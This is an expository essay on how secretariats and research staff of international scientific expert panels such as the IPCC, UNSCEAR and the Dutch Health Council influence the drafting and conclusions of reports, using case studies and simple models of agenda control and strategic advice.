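# Research staff and secretariats in international scientific expert panels: their influence on drafting and conclusions

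## Who does what in an international expert panel

An international expert panel is a group appointed by governments or an international organisation, for its members' knowledge or standing, to assess evidence and issue a report in their collective name. One of the oldest still active is the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), established in 1955. It reviews the sources of ionising radiation and its effects on health and the environment. Later panels cover climate, biodiversity, the oceans, chemicals and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

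A panel's report carries its members' names, but other people can do much of the work. They may be employees of the secretariat, the office that serves the panel, or research staff, who gather evidence and write but are not members. These staff may plan the outline, search the literature, draft chapters and sort the comments on drafts. It is hard to judge whether this changes a panel's conclusions without knowing how such bodies divide their work.

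### Why governments appoint panels

Officials convene expert panels mainly because they need knowledge they do not have. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) analysed interviews with 35 senior staff at the headquarters of the World Health Organization (WHO). The main motive they described was to get independent advice on technical matters that the organisation could not settle internally. Other motives were to draw attention to neglected issues, give many countries a sense that the advice was partly theirs, and try out ideas that WHO was not yet ready to back. One interviewee said that a committee sometimes exists to provide "political cover" when there is little need for its technical input. Another explained that WHO can print a notice that the opinions are the experts' own, which leaves the experts free to speak and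 protects the organisation from member states that dislike the result. These accounts come from people at a single organisation, but the remark about political cover reflects badly on WHO, which makes it easier to believe.

A panel, unlike a regulator, sets no rules and punishes nobody. UNSCEAR evaluates the risks of radiation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency and others use its evaluations to shape safety standards. The UN's new AI panel also will not "set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) argues that separating assessment from regulation protects credibility by insulating experts from political pressure. It supports the claim with examples but does not test it against panels that also regulate. The separation also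 leaves governments free to ignore the findings. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected an international assessment of agricultural science that more than 400 experts had worked on between 2005 and 2008.

Delegates to a negotiating body speak on instructions from their governments, whereas members of an expert panel normally serve in a personal capacity. But WHO staff told Gopinathan and colleagues that they have to remind experts that they are not there to represent their government or employer.

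The name of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is likely to mislead newcomers, because the "Panel" is an assembly of 195 governments. The scientists who assess the literature are its authors, and they are the nearest equivalent to the members of an ordinary panel. Governments then go through the summary for policymakers, the short version of the assessment, line by line before they release it, so the process ends in something very like a negotiation.

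### Roles, pay and signatures

Names and details differ from panel to panel, but the usual pattern looks like this.

| Role | Main task | Pay and hours | Name on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing body, such as an assembly of states or a director-general | Sets the mandate; chooses or confirms members | Diplomats and officials with many other duties | As sponsor |
| Chair, or bureau (a small elected committee) | Steers the work; at some panels picks the authors | Usually part-time and unpaid by the panel | Yes |
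| Members | Judge the evidence and agree the conclusions | Part-time, often unpaid | Yes, and they answer for it |
| Secretariat | Meetings, budget, publication; sometimes substantive work | Salaried, mostly full-time | In the acknowledgements, if at all |
| Research staff | Search, summarise, draft | Salaried or on contract, often full-time | Varies |
| Outside reviewers | Comment on drafts | Usually unpaid, for a few days | Listed, without endorsing the text |

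Experts can far outnumber staff. The climate panel (IPCC) had 831 unpaid experts for its fifth assessment, chosen from 3,000 nominees, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. *Climate change assessments*, a 2010 review that the UN and the IPCC commissioned from the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reported that the central secretariat had ten staff at the time. WHO also pays its experts nothing beyond their expenses because, one of its staff said, a paid member would have a conflict of interest. The rule protects members' independence from the organisation, but they have to fit the report around another job while the staff work on it every day.

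An international expert panel's work can depend on a few salaried staff. OIOS's *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026), by the UN's internal auditors, examined UNSCEAR's office in Vienna, which has eight posts. In March 2026 four of them were vacant, and the committee had to postpone the annual session due that May and could not approve timetables for new evaluations. The auditors attributed this to the vacancies and to a dispute over the terms of reference for an interim head. They also described a divided line of command, in which the head of the office answers to the committee on substance and to the UN Environment Programme on administration. In 2025 the committee complained that the Programme seemed to want the committee to support the Programme's work, rather than the reverse.

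A signature shows who is responsible for a report, but it is weak evidence of who wrote it and no evidence that the other people listed agree with it. Twelve experts reviewed a draft of the InterAcademy Council's own report, but they were not asked to endorse its conclusions and did not see the final version. One person can also hold several roles. *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* opens by describing a member of a technical support unit (the temporary team that serves one of the IPCC's working groups) who scheduled the assessment, supported the chair, and was an author of the technical summary.

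### One report from start to finish

Suppose the UN General Assembly wants a report on microplastics in drinking water. It appoints a panel of twenty members, gives them two years, and provides a secretariat of six. The real rules to compare with this hypothetical case are mostly those the IPCC (2013) adopted for its own reports, which describe each stage in some detail.

A panel's work begins with setting its scope. At the IPCC, a scoping meeting drafts an outline, and governments then decide whether to have a report at all and what it will cover. The microplastics panel has no scoping meeting. Instead, its members receive a background paper at their first session with six proposed questions written by staff. If the staff leave out a topic, such as bottled water, a member has to notice the omission. It is ordinary practice for staff to do this kind of preparation. Gopinathan and colleagues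 found that WHO staff help to clarify a committee's mandate, specify the expected product and prepare the background documents.

The next step is to choose authors. The IPCC's bureaux select them from lists that governments and observer organisations supply, and may add others whose publications they know. Our imaginary panel already has its members but needs outside specialists to help with chapters, and the staff propose the names. Several of the WHO interviewees warned that short deadlines push staff towards people they already know, and one had seen the same group of experts attend meeting after meeting until only one view was left.

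Someone then has to search the literature, which means choosing databases, search terms, languages and a closing date. The IPCC makes its author teams responsible for the quality of every source, tells them to give priority to peer-reviewed work, and rules out blogs and social media. Even so, the InterAcademy Council found in 2010 that the IPCC did not document how its authors selected what to assess. On the microplastics panel, a staff researcher runs the search and might decide to leave out unpublished tests by water companies. That decision may be right, but the draft won't show what was left out, and a panel member from another field is unlikely to notice.

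Under IPCC rules, lead authors prepare the first draft, but they "may not necessarily write original text themselves", and contributing authors can supply text, graphs or data for them to incorporate. An IPCC "author" is therefore responsible for a section but may not have written it. In a hypothetical case, a staff scientist spends four months on the chapter about health effects, and the panel members read it on the flight to their next meeting. She has decided whether to call the evidence of harm "limited" or "emerging" and which study to present first.

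The draft goes out for review. The IPCC holds two formal rounds, one for experts and one for experts and governments together. Staff may control who sees the draft. A guide from the InterAcademy Partnership (2025) explains that for the IPCC's special report on cities, reviewers had to register, declare some expertise and wait for a technical support unit to approve the form before seeing the draft. Sorting the comments is a bigger job. Drafts of the IPCC's fourth assessment drew 90,000 comments, an average of a few thousand per chapter. The InterAcademy Council proposed that review editors, who are scientists with no part in writing the chapter, should pick out the most significant issues so that authors could concentrate on those. A panel without review editors will probably leave this selection to its staff, who then decide which objections the members discuss.

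During revision, the IPCC's lead authors make the final decisions on their chapters, but they must record scientifically valid views that differ from the consensus. The microplastics staff draft a reply to each comment and, where needed, a new sentence, so they judge whether an objection is a matter of wording or a dispute for the members. Such judgements are hard to avoid under any rules. For example, once governments have accepted an IPCC report, authors may change it only to match the summary or to make "grammatical or minor editorial changes", and someone has to decide which changes are minor. The InterAcademy Partnership notes that the IPCC publishes the review comments and the authors' responses, which lets outsiders check some of these decisions afterwards.

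Busy people read the summary. In the IPCC's terms, governments "accept" the long report when they find it comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed each line, and "approve" the summary after going through every line. The co-chairs of the working group are responsible for the first draft of the summary. On the microplastics panel, the staff write it and choose which ten of the two hundred findings to include.

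The final step is the launch, which involves a press notice, a headline figure and a spokesperson. On the microplastics panel, staff choose the headline figure. After the launch, an IPCC technical support unit decides on corrections to typographical errors under the co-chairs' supervision, while disputed errors of substance go to the authors and the bureau.

### Three ways to divide the writing

The cases differ most in who produces the first full text.

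In some panels, the members write the report and the staff handle administration. The UN's assessment of the world's oceans seems to work this way. Its *Guidelines for the writing process and for the review process* provide for a Group of Experts, assisted by a wider Pool of Experts, and its secretariat is a division of the UN's legal office.

In other panels, the members write and the staff edit and coordinate. The IPCC's working groups and their support units work this way. The staff chase late chapters, remove contradictions between sections and keep terms consistent. This editing can become authorship, since there is often more than one way to reconcile two contradictory chapters.

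Under staff drafting, people who are not members write the first full text, and the members amend or approve it. UNSCEAR partly fits this model. Its secretariat plans and manages the scientific evaluations, consultants help to carry them out, and the documents then go to the committee for "scrutiny", in the words of UNIS Vienna, the UN's information service there. But working groups of experts also take part, and the secretariat has attributed some recent delays to late contributions from the committee. It is not possible to tell from these formal roles who wrote which paragraph.

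### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

An assessment can be good in one respect and poor in another. The most common way to keep these respects apart comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), who argue that scientific information is more likely to influence action when it has three qualities at the same time. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, had defined them in a working paper the year before:

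- Credibility is whether an audience sees the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. The IPCC's fourth assessment put its credibility at risk when authors attached "high confidence" to statements with little evidence behind them, a fault that the InterAcademy Council criticised.
- Relevance, which they call salience, is whether the information bears on the choices that the audience faces. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s answered questions in which the parties to the biodiversity treaty had little interest, and they largely ignored it.
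- Legitimacy is whether the audience sees the process as unbiased and fair to different interests. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that the process lacked their scientists and their perspectives.

Cash and colleagues found that an assessment seriously lacking any one of the three qualities can fail even if it has the other two, and that efforts to raise one may lower another. Involving officials, for instance, makes the work more relevant but may lead outsiders to suspect that politics has distorted the science. Their evidence comes from water management, farm research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, so applying it to the staff of expert panels is an extrapolation. Their findings do fit what WHO staff reported. Some saw themselves as neutral administrators who must stay out of the deliberations to protect legitimacy. Others wanted to act as brokers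 and tell the experts what governments could use, which would make the advice more relevant. One staff member described how hard it was to hold back after concluding that the committee should be recommending something else.

According to Cash and colleagues, readers who cannot check the science themselves judge it by proxies, including who took part. Famous members therefore lend credibility to a text whether or not they wrote it. The framework's three definitions all concern what an audience perceives, but a process can look fair because outsiders don't know how it works. A stricter sense of legitimacy requires the procedure to give the people it affects good reason to accept the result. Undisclosed staff drafting could look legitimate to an audience without meeting this stricter standard.

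## How drafting and expertise give staff influence

Staff have influenced a panel's conclusion if the same members would have reached a different one with different staff or none. They can do this without being dishonest. The staff scientist on the imaginary microplastics panel, for example, did nothing wrong when she chose which study to present first.

The Health Council of the Netherlands (Gezondheidsraad) openly relies on its staff to draft reports. It advises the Dutch government and parliament, mostly through temporary committees of outside experts. Under its *Informatiebrochure voor commissies* (2024), each committee normally has two scientific secretaries, employed by the council, who write the report. Committee members can comment on the text but have no author's rights in it. The council is a national body, but its secretaries do nearly all the jobs that could give staff influence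 on an international panel.

### Six sources of influence

Staff can first exert influence when the question is chosen. A Health Council secretary writes an opening paper that explores the problem, lists the expertise the committee will need and suggests people who have it. If the paper presents a contaminated food only as a question of toxicity, the committee will probably consist of toxicologists and may never discuss the harm of frightening people away from a nutritious food.

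Staff then filter the literature, which can change the balance of evidence in a draft even when every summary is accurate. For example, twenty of forty studies of a chemical might find harm. A researcher might keep only the twelve that measured exposure directly, which may well be good science. If nine of those twelve find harm, the share finding harm rises from half to three-quarters.

The first draft matters because everyone who works on the text afterwards is amending it. Before the Health Council's secretaries write a report, they and the council's editors outline the argument, and the committee discusses the outline. First versions can last a long time. *Introduction* (Jörgens, Kolleck and Well, 2024), a review of research on international secretariats, cites a finding by the political scientist Sikina Jinnah about the UN biodiversity convention. She traced nearly all the tools that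 member governments used to manage overlaps with other treaties to one document that the secretariat produced in 1995.

Staff who sort the comments on a draft also choose which objections the members discuss. The Health Council limits this discretion by sending most drafts to a standing group of 25 to 30 council members, and the committee has to report back on how it handled their remarks. The secretaries write the text, so they presumably also revise it after this review.

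Staff also have far more time than members. A Health Council committee typically meets six to eight times for two or three hours, or 12 to 24 hours in total. The council had 25.4 full-time scientific posts in the 2019–2020 session, according to an answer to a question in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. It publishes about 25 reports a year, so each report gets roughly one person-year of scientific work. Ten members who attended every meeting would together spend three to six working weeks in meetings. This comparison is crude because it leaves out members' reading at home and the staff's other duties. Staff can widen the gap by sending drafts late, because members who get a long draft two days before a meeting won't rewrite much of it.

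The last source of staff influence is institutional memory. Most Health Council committees dissolve once they have delivered their report, but the secretaries stay on to serve other committees. They know how an earlier committee settled a similar dispute and what the rules allow. A newcomer who is told "we have always done it this way" has little basis for disputing it. Jörgens and colleagues list expertise and institutional memory among the main reasons scholars expect secretariats to have influence.

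### Members who can only accept or reject

Several of these mechanisms are forms of agenda control, the power to decide which questions and wordings a group can choose between. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) provides the standard model, which concerns public budgets. An official proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget. The official can exploit the voters' dislike of the fallback.

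The same reasoning applies to a panel deciding how strongly to warn about a danger. Suppose the strength of the warning is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The median member, with as many colleagues wanting a stronger warning as a weaker one, wants 5, and the drafter wants 9. If the panel rejects the draft, the previous report stands, with a warning of 2.

The median member prefers whichever text is closer to 5. The fallback, at 2, is three points away, so she will accept any draft from 2 to 8 (assuming she accepts one that is exactly as far from 5 as the fallback). Members who want a stronger warning than she does will also vote for 8 over 2, and with her they form a majority. A draft at 9 would fail, so the drafter writes 8 and the panel adopts it. The adopted text is three points stronger than the median member wanted, even though she voted for it and nobody deceived her.

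If the previous report had a warning of 4, the median member would accept only texts between 4 and 6, and the drafter would get 6. If the previous report had no warning, the fallback would be 0, she would accept anything on the scale, and the drafter would get the full 9. So the drafter gains most when the fallback is bad. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, a follow-up by Romer and Rosenthal (1979), develops this point and calls the fallback the "reversion point". For an expert panel, the fallback may be no report, after two years of work and with the launch already announced. Most members would accept a good deal of wording they dislike to avoid that.

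In principle, free amendment removes the drafter's advantage. If any member can propose a change and the panel votes on it, a text at 5 beats every alternative, whatever the drafter wrote first. Most expert panels do let members propose changes, but amending takes work. A member has to spot the passage, find evidence for a different one, write it and persuade colleagues during a short meeting. Suppose all members want 5 but none thinks a passage only one point off is worth redrafting. The drafter can then write 6 and keep it. A late draft makes amendment harder, and a panel with a formal right to amend can end up with little more than a choice between accepting and rejecting the text.

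Many panels seek consensus rather than a majority, which can limit the drafter's influence. If one member wants a warning of 3 and the fallback is 2, he will accept nothing above 4. If he is prepared to block the report, the drafter gets 4 instead of 8. But this also lets the most reluctant member keep the warning below the level the median member wanted. A lone member might not use that power if he would be blamed for the report's failure.

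### Members who cannot judge the evidence

The members in Romer and Rosenthal's model know what they want, but a generalist on a panel about an unfamiliar science may want only a warning that fits the facts, without knowing what they are. The staff know the facts but may favor a particular conclusion. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much an adviser with a known bias can convey to a decision-maker.

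In a simple version, the true severity of a danger lies between 0 and 1, and members think every value equally likely. They want the report's severity rating to match the truth, and their loss is the square of the error. The staff know the true severity but want the rating to be higher by b, their bias. Members know about this bias but cannot check what the staff tell them, and the staff face no penalty for exaggerating.

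Suppose b = 0.1, so the staff want members to choose a figure 0.1 above the true severity. If members believed exact figures, staff who knew the severity to be 0.25 would report 0.35. Members would expect this and subtract 0.1, which would give the staff reason to add more. Members therefore can't rely on exact figures, but they can rely on a vaguer report that says only whether the severity is below or above 0.3. Members who hear "below" choose the middle of that range, 0.15, and members who hear "above" choose 0.65. At a true severity of 0.25, the staff would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so they truthfully report "below". At 0.35, they would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so they truthfully report "above". They are indifferent at exactly 0.3.

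A boundary of 0.3 is therefore the only one at which neither side has reason to behave differently, and with this bias no finer division works. The members' expected loss is about 0.031. They would do better to let staff decide the rating. Staff would always set it 0.1 too high, but the loss would be only 0.1 squared, or 0.01.

The table repeats the calculation for other biases.

| Staff bias | The most that advice can convey | Expected loss if members decide | Expected loss if staff decide |
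|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Which of three ranges, divided at about 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.09 |

At a bias of 0.3, members ignore the staff and choose 0.5, which is slightly better than letting the staff decide. The two options give equal losses at a bias of about 0.29. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

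The ranges in the table are narrower at the low end. Staff known to lean towards alarm convey more information when they report that a danger is small, because that report goes against their leaning.

The comparison between taking advice and handing over the decision comes from *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002), which shows that a principal, here the panel, does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The same staff bias can meet this condition for a generalist panel and fail it for a specialist one. Suppose a specialist panel already knows that the severity lies between 0.2 and 0.7. If the staff have a bias of 0.2, the specialists can ignore them, choose 0.45 and expect a loss of about 0.021, whereas letting the staff decide would raise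 the expected loss to 0.04. Generalists who know only that the severity lies between 0 and 1 would lose 0.061 by deciding on the staff's advice, so they should let the same staff decide. Generalists can therefore reasonably adopt a draft almost unchanged, provided they have a fair idea of the drafter's bias. If they do so thinking the bias is 0.1 when it is 0.5, their loss is 0.25, three times what they would lose by ignoring the staff.

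Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. In the first model, the members' veto is the only thing that keeps the drafter at 8 instead of 9, but it works because they can see where the draft lies on the scale. Members who can't may reject a sound draft because they suspect bias. Staff who expect this suspicion have reason to write whatever will pass, so the draft reflects less of what they know. A right of approval therefore protects a panel mainly when some of its members can judge the text. In some cases, Dessein found, the principal does best to delegate to an intermediary, which on an expert panel might be a chair whose views lie between those of the members and those of the staff.

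### What the models leave out

Both models reduce a report to one number and the staff to one person with a fixed leaning. Real staff often start without a settled view, may not notice the leaning they do have, and disagree with one another. Two drafters with opposite biases can expose each other's exaggerations, and so can outside reviewers who know the literature.

Staff are also less free to lie than the advisers in Sobel and Crawford's model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts that approach with an older one in which information is verifiable, so an adviser can withhold it but cannot lie. Expert reports fall between the two. Readers can check a footnote, and a staff scientist who misreported a study would risk her reputation and probably her job. These professional norms make staff more informative than the table suggests. They do less to prevent selective use of studies,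 because a member who doesn't know that a study exists won't ask why it is missing.

The models also measure only how close the result comes to what members want or to the truth. They don't account for whether the people responsible for a report made its judgements themselves, which some readers will care about even when the staff are right.

### Evidence from environmental secretariats

*Managers of global change* (Biermann and Siebenhüner, 2009) is the largest comparison of secretariats, with nine in-depth case studies of international bureaucracies that deal with the environment. These include the offices that serve the treaties on climate, biodiversity, desertification and ozone, as well as parts of larger organisations such as the World Bank. The project began in 2000 and distinguished the officials in each organisation from the governments that formally decide, because earlier research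 had often treated the two as a single actor.

The researchers distinguished three kinds of influence. Cognitive influence changes what people know or believe about a problem, normative influence shapes the rules that governments agree on, and executive influence works through practical help in carrying out those rules. Cognitive influence is the closest to what an expert panel's staff could have. As an example, Biermann recalls in *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene* the finding that the concept of "desertification" would have been less prominent without the efforts of the desertification treaty's secretariat. The same secretariat was pivotal in setting up a permanent committee to review how countries carried out the treaty, against the wishes of most donor countries.

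The ozone treaties had a tiny secretariat, but Biermann describes its officials' role as powerful. The secretariat of the UN climate convention (a different body from the IPCC) had much less freedom to act. Per-Olof Busch, who studied it for the project, described it as living in a "straitjacket" because governments disagreed sharply and tolerated no initiative from officials. Later researchers found that it gained freedom after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, when governments no longer provided collective leadership. The project's overall comparison attributed much of the variation in influence to leadership and staff, but the climate case suggests that how closely governments watch a secretariat also matters.

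The biodiversity secretariat traditionally drafted the decisions that governments then negotiated. Siebenhüner found that governments usually amended or rewrote its drafts on highly contested issues, while its proposals on technical issues often passed with only minor changes. This may be because amending a draft takes effort and governments do it only on issues they care about, or because the technical proposals were already what governments wanted.

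Findings about treaty secretariats apply only imperfectly to expert panels. Diplomats amend a treaty secretariat's drafts, and they know their government's position before they see the text. A panel member may have no position yet, which would give the first draft more influence. But a panel of specialists knows the science better than most diplomats do. Much of the disputed wording on a scientific panel also looks technical, such as whether evidence is "limited" or "emerging", so the distinction that protected governments on the contested biodiversity issues may be harder to draw.

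### Inside the Health Council

Dutch officials invited Wiebe Bijker, Roland Bal and Ruud Hendriks to observe the Health Council's committees at work. In *Preserving a Space for Science in an Age of Democracy*, Collins (2010) reviews their book, *The Paradox of Scientific Authority* (2009). He notes that they were present at various stages of decisions and interviewed the principal people involved, and that they knew the invitation posed a problem for their objectivity. Their earlier account of the research, in a centenary volume from the Gezondheidsraad (2003), covered ten case studies of reports, 77 open interviews and nine focus groups.

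Bal, Hendriks and Bijker found that the council helped to shape the questions that the ministry officially sent for its committees to answer, and that the committees kept changing these questions while they worked, sometimes until the last moment. Their main example is a report on vitamin A and birth defects by a committee set up in June 1993. Northern European countries had begun to advise women who were or might become pregnant to eat less liver, because animal livers contained very high concentrations of the vitamin. The committee soon found that crucial data were missing, and the literature contained only one reported case of birth defects after a woman had eaten excessive amounts of liver.

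The toxicologists on the committee argued that women should avoid liver products even though the danger was uncertain, since they could get vitamin A from other foods. The doctors thought a blanket warning would cause anxiety out of proportion to the evidence. The committee wanted to issue a single piece of advice. After the council's chair intervened, among other things, it treated the matter as a toxicological problem and advised these women against eating liver products. The ministry distanced itself from the advice on the day it was published. The chairs of the Health Council and its sister body for nutrition later stood by their definition of the problem, but after new calculations they conceded that one liver product a day on bread was acceptable.

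The case is good evidence that how a question is defined can determine the answer, since the same limited data supported both positions. It offers little evidence about staff, because the person known to have intervened was the council's chair and the published account does not describe what the secretaries did.

Bal, Hendriks and Bijker also found that in most of their cases the committee reached its conclusions early, often in the first three months of a process that frequently took more than a year. Committees spent most of the remaining time refining the argument for those conclusions and adding support from the literature. If members had settled the answer before the secretaries wrote a full draft, the drafting can't have changed it much, and the secretaries' later work mostly justified a decision others had made. But the secretary's opening paper, the first selection of literature and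 the choice of members also have most effect in those first three months. Staff influence at the Health Council is therefore more likely to be found in the opening paper than in the drafts of the report.

Wording still mattered to how outsiders received the advice. In a 1995 report on dyslexia, the committee faced rival theories of the cause and rival professions that wanted to treat it. The report began with a definition based only on observable features of reading and spelling, and noted that its central term implied no cause. It then set out a sequence of steps, including up to six months of extra help at school, and gave each profession a place in it. This kept the dispute over causes out of the recommendations. The researchers who describe this example of careful drafting credit the text to "the committee" throughout, so their account doesn't show who came up with the approach.

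Van Mil, in 't Veld and colleagues (2022), in *Periodieke evaluatie Gezondheidsraad 2017-2021*, surveyed all 108 members of the council, of whom 59 replied, and held interviews. They concluded that committee members were very satisfied with the quality of the secretariat's support. This is evidence against staff forcing texts on unwilling experts, but it doesn't show that staff had little influence, because members would also be satisfied with staff who had persuaded them. The evaluation also found that advice on COVID-19 often took weeks or even days, whereas earlier reports had usually taken more than a year. The shorter time leaves members fewer chances to replace a first draft, although the evaluators do not suggest in their summary that staff took over.

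The researchers recommended that committees continue to deliberate in private so that members could speak freely. In *Democratisation of scientific advice*, a letter to the medical journal *BMJ*, Kemm (2005) objected that they had wrongly assumed an advisory committee alone should decide how to frame the question, which kinds of evidence to favour and how to present the result. Staff prepare these decisions. If Kemm is right, outsiders should have a say in them too, and it isn't enough for members to control their secretaries.

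### Why influence is hard to measure

Jörgens and colleagues observe that concrete examples of secretariat influence are still relatively scarce, which they attribute mainly to the difficulty of studying it. Much of what officials do is hidden, and it is hard to link an official's action to a change in the outcome. Officials also tend to conceal their preferences or present them as somebody else's, because their authority depends partly on appearing neutral.

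A deeper difficulty is that different preferences among members and staff can produce the same text. A panel that publishes a warning of 8 may have had a median member who wanted 8, or one who wanted 5 and faced a drafter who wanted 9. Counting amendments does not solve this. Members may leave a draft alone because the staff steered them, or because the staff correctly guessed what they wanted. In the second case, the members controlled the text even though they did not amend it. Heavy amendment does not rule out staff influence either, since members can rewrite every sentence of a chapter without questioning which studies it covers.

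Some researchers map who exchanges information with whom. One such survey found that the climate convention's secretariat was among the five most central organisations in the negotiations before the Paris Agreement. Jörgens and colleagues acknowledge that mapping a network shows only potential influence. A secretariat can be central simply because it handles logistics such as booking rooms.

Better evidence would compare a record of members' views before they saw any staff paper with what they signed. A stricter test would give two similar panels the same evidence but different first drafts. Failing that, successive drafts and dated comments can show when a conclusion first appeared and who proposed it. Dutch law lets outsiders request many of a Health Council committee's papers and emails once the work is finished, but not opinions that identify a person. The full minutes stay confidential,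 and the summary available to outsiders leaves out who held which view.

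## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and its technical support units

Outsiders can see more of the drafting at the IPCC than at the Health Council. Besides reading the published review comments, researchers have interviewed its staff and watched its meetings. The IPCC is also a demanding test of whether staff matter, because it has hundreds of specialist authors and governments go through the summary line by line. If staff can influence a report under those conditions, they could probably do it more easily on a small panel of generalists.

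### Governments, bureau, secretariat and authors

*Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) reports that about 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend a plenary meeting and around 40 take an active part in the decisions. Governments elect the bureau, which runs one assessment cycle of roughly five to eight years. There are three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and Working Group III ways to limit emissions. Each has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

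The secretariat in Geneva is the only permanent office. Its 15 staff organise meetings, publicise the reports and manage the trust fund that pays for people from developing countries to travel, but they have no direct part in producing the assessments. Each working group has a technical support unit (TSU) for that work. The government of the developed-country co-chair pays for the unit, which normally sits in or near the co-chair's own institution and closes when the assessment cycle ends.

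The current cycle, the seventh, has 664 volunteer authors. The IPCC tells lead authors to expect several months of work spread over the years, and a co-chair officially spends half of her working time on it.

### From the outline to the approval session

A new co-chair's first task is to hire the technical support unit. The staff then help prepare the scoping meeting. For the fifth assessment, the units helped the bureau choose the 186 experts and government representatives who took part. The co-chairs and staff bring a first outline, known as a "straw man", to the meeting, so the experts start from an existing text. Afterwards the co-chairs and staff polish the resulting outline and send it to governments for comment and approval.

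Governments treat a report's outline as a contract, so they check it closely. In 2018, Saudi Arabia objected to passages about national climate pledges in a special report on 1.5°C of warming, on the grounds that governments had kept the topic out of the outline. In October 2009, governments rewrote much of the outline for Working Group III, which called for separate assessments of the policies of developed and developing countries. Switzerland said the line between the two groups was hard to draw. Saudi Arabia defended it because the UN climate convention makes the same distinction. The first draft of an outline is unlikely to settle a question on which governments already have firm positions.

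Staff have more discretion in choosing authors. For the sixth assessment, governments and other organisations nominated 2,858 people. The units measured the nominees' standing with citation counts and similar indices and drew up shortlists with the bureau, which also had to balance regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. The choice of index affects who is shortlisted. A Reuters ranking of the 1,000 leading climate scientists included only five from Africa. Bureau members can correct for such imbalances by adding names or adjusting the measure for a region. The full bureau must also accept the lists, and in the fifth cycle it asked Working Group I to reconsider the geographical balance of its list.

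Once the authors start work, the staff are their main point of contact. They write guidance notes for authors on which topics governments argued over, how to express uncertainty and how to treat sources that have not been peer-reviewed. They organise four meetings of lead authors and enforce the deadlines. They also manage the review, which in the sixth cycle brought more than 60,000 comments on the first drafts and more than 120,000 on the second. Authors reply to the comments, and review editors are supposed to check that they do so properly. The staff then edit and compile the chapters for the approval session, where the co-chairs take governments through the summary for five days or more.

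### Who gains from hosting a unit

Hannah Hughes, a political scientist at Aberystwyth University, came to study the technical support units through her 2010 interviews with IPCC authors and co-chairs. They kept describing work that she could not class as either science or politics, and the units, which earlier scholars had barely mentioned, did much of this work. She conducted 41 interviews between 2010 and 2019, visited units at Stanford University and Imperial College London, and observed a plenary meeting in Busan, South Korea, in 2010 and two approval sessions in 2022.

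Hughes found that each technical support unit has between five and fifteen staff, who are the only people at the IPCC working full-time on a report. One or two of them are scientists with IPCC experience, often as authors or delegates, and she judges that the heads and science leads have intellectual influence over the content. She argues that people at the IPCC listen to someone mainly because of their scientific reputation or their practical knowledge of how the assessment is going. The staff have more of this practical knowledge than anyone else, so secretariat officials, bureau members and delegates consult them before meetings.

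The co-chair and country that host a technical support unit benefit most from it. Hughes and colleagues write that the scientific vision, expertise and research networks of the developed-country co-chairs have dominated the reports. The co-chair from a developing country gets regular updates and is asked for views, but the staff mainly serve the host co-chair, who works near them. This has begun to change, with some staff working alongside the developing-country co-chairs in the sixth cycle and those countries' governments making more effort to pay for support of their own.

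A host government talks to its unit regularly and arrives at meetings better informed than others. Hughes counted who spoke from the floor at the Busan meeting and found that the ten most active governments all had a member on the bureau. Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the ten, and all four had hosted units in recent cycles. But the count covers only one meeting, and governments that care about climate policy would probably speak often and seek bureau seats anyway.

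American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks are better evidence that governments expect a return on the money they spend hosting a technical support unit. Before the 2008 bureau election, US diplomats lobbied the IPCC's chair and several delegations to make their candidate, Chris Field, co-chair of Working Group II and to keep an Iranian from becoming the other co-chair. They wrote that having an American co-chair significantly helped US interests on climate change. The cables don't show that any unit altered a finding.

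In 2008 governments set up a task group to review the secretariat's staffing, and the secretariat's head, Renate Christ, asked for two scientific officers to help with themes that cut across the three working groups and with assessing "grey" literature, meaning reports not published in academic journals. The task group refused, replying that the technical support units provided the IPCC's in-house scientific expertise and that the secretariat should keep to corporate and administrative matters. The request also brought the secretariat into conflict with unit staff, and Hughes concludes that it lost authority as a result. The IPCC's scientific staff therefore still work for bodies funded by a few wealthy governments, and the only permanent office has no scientists of its own who could check their work.

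### Lessons for a panel on drug-resistant infections

Hughes and colleagues used this research to advise the designers of a new international panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive drugs that once killed them. They also drew on roundtables and interviews with 14 people, including two former heads of units. Their main advice is that the people who will have to act on the reports should help produce them, and that poorer countries should be able to participate fully in the work, not just attend meetings. The IPCC's trust fund, for example, pays for delegates' travel, but some have had to fly home before an overrunning meeting reached its decisions.

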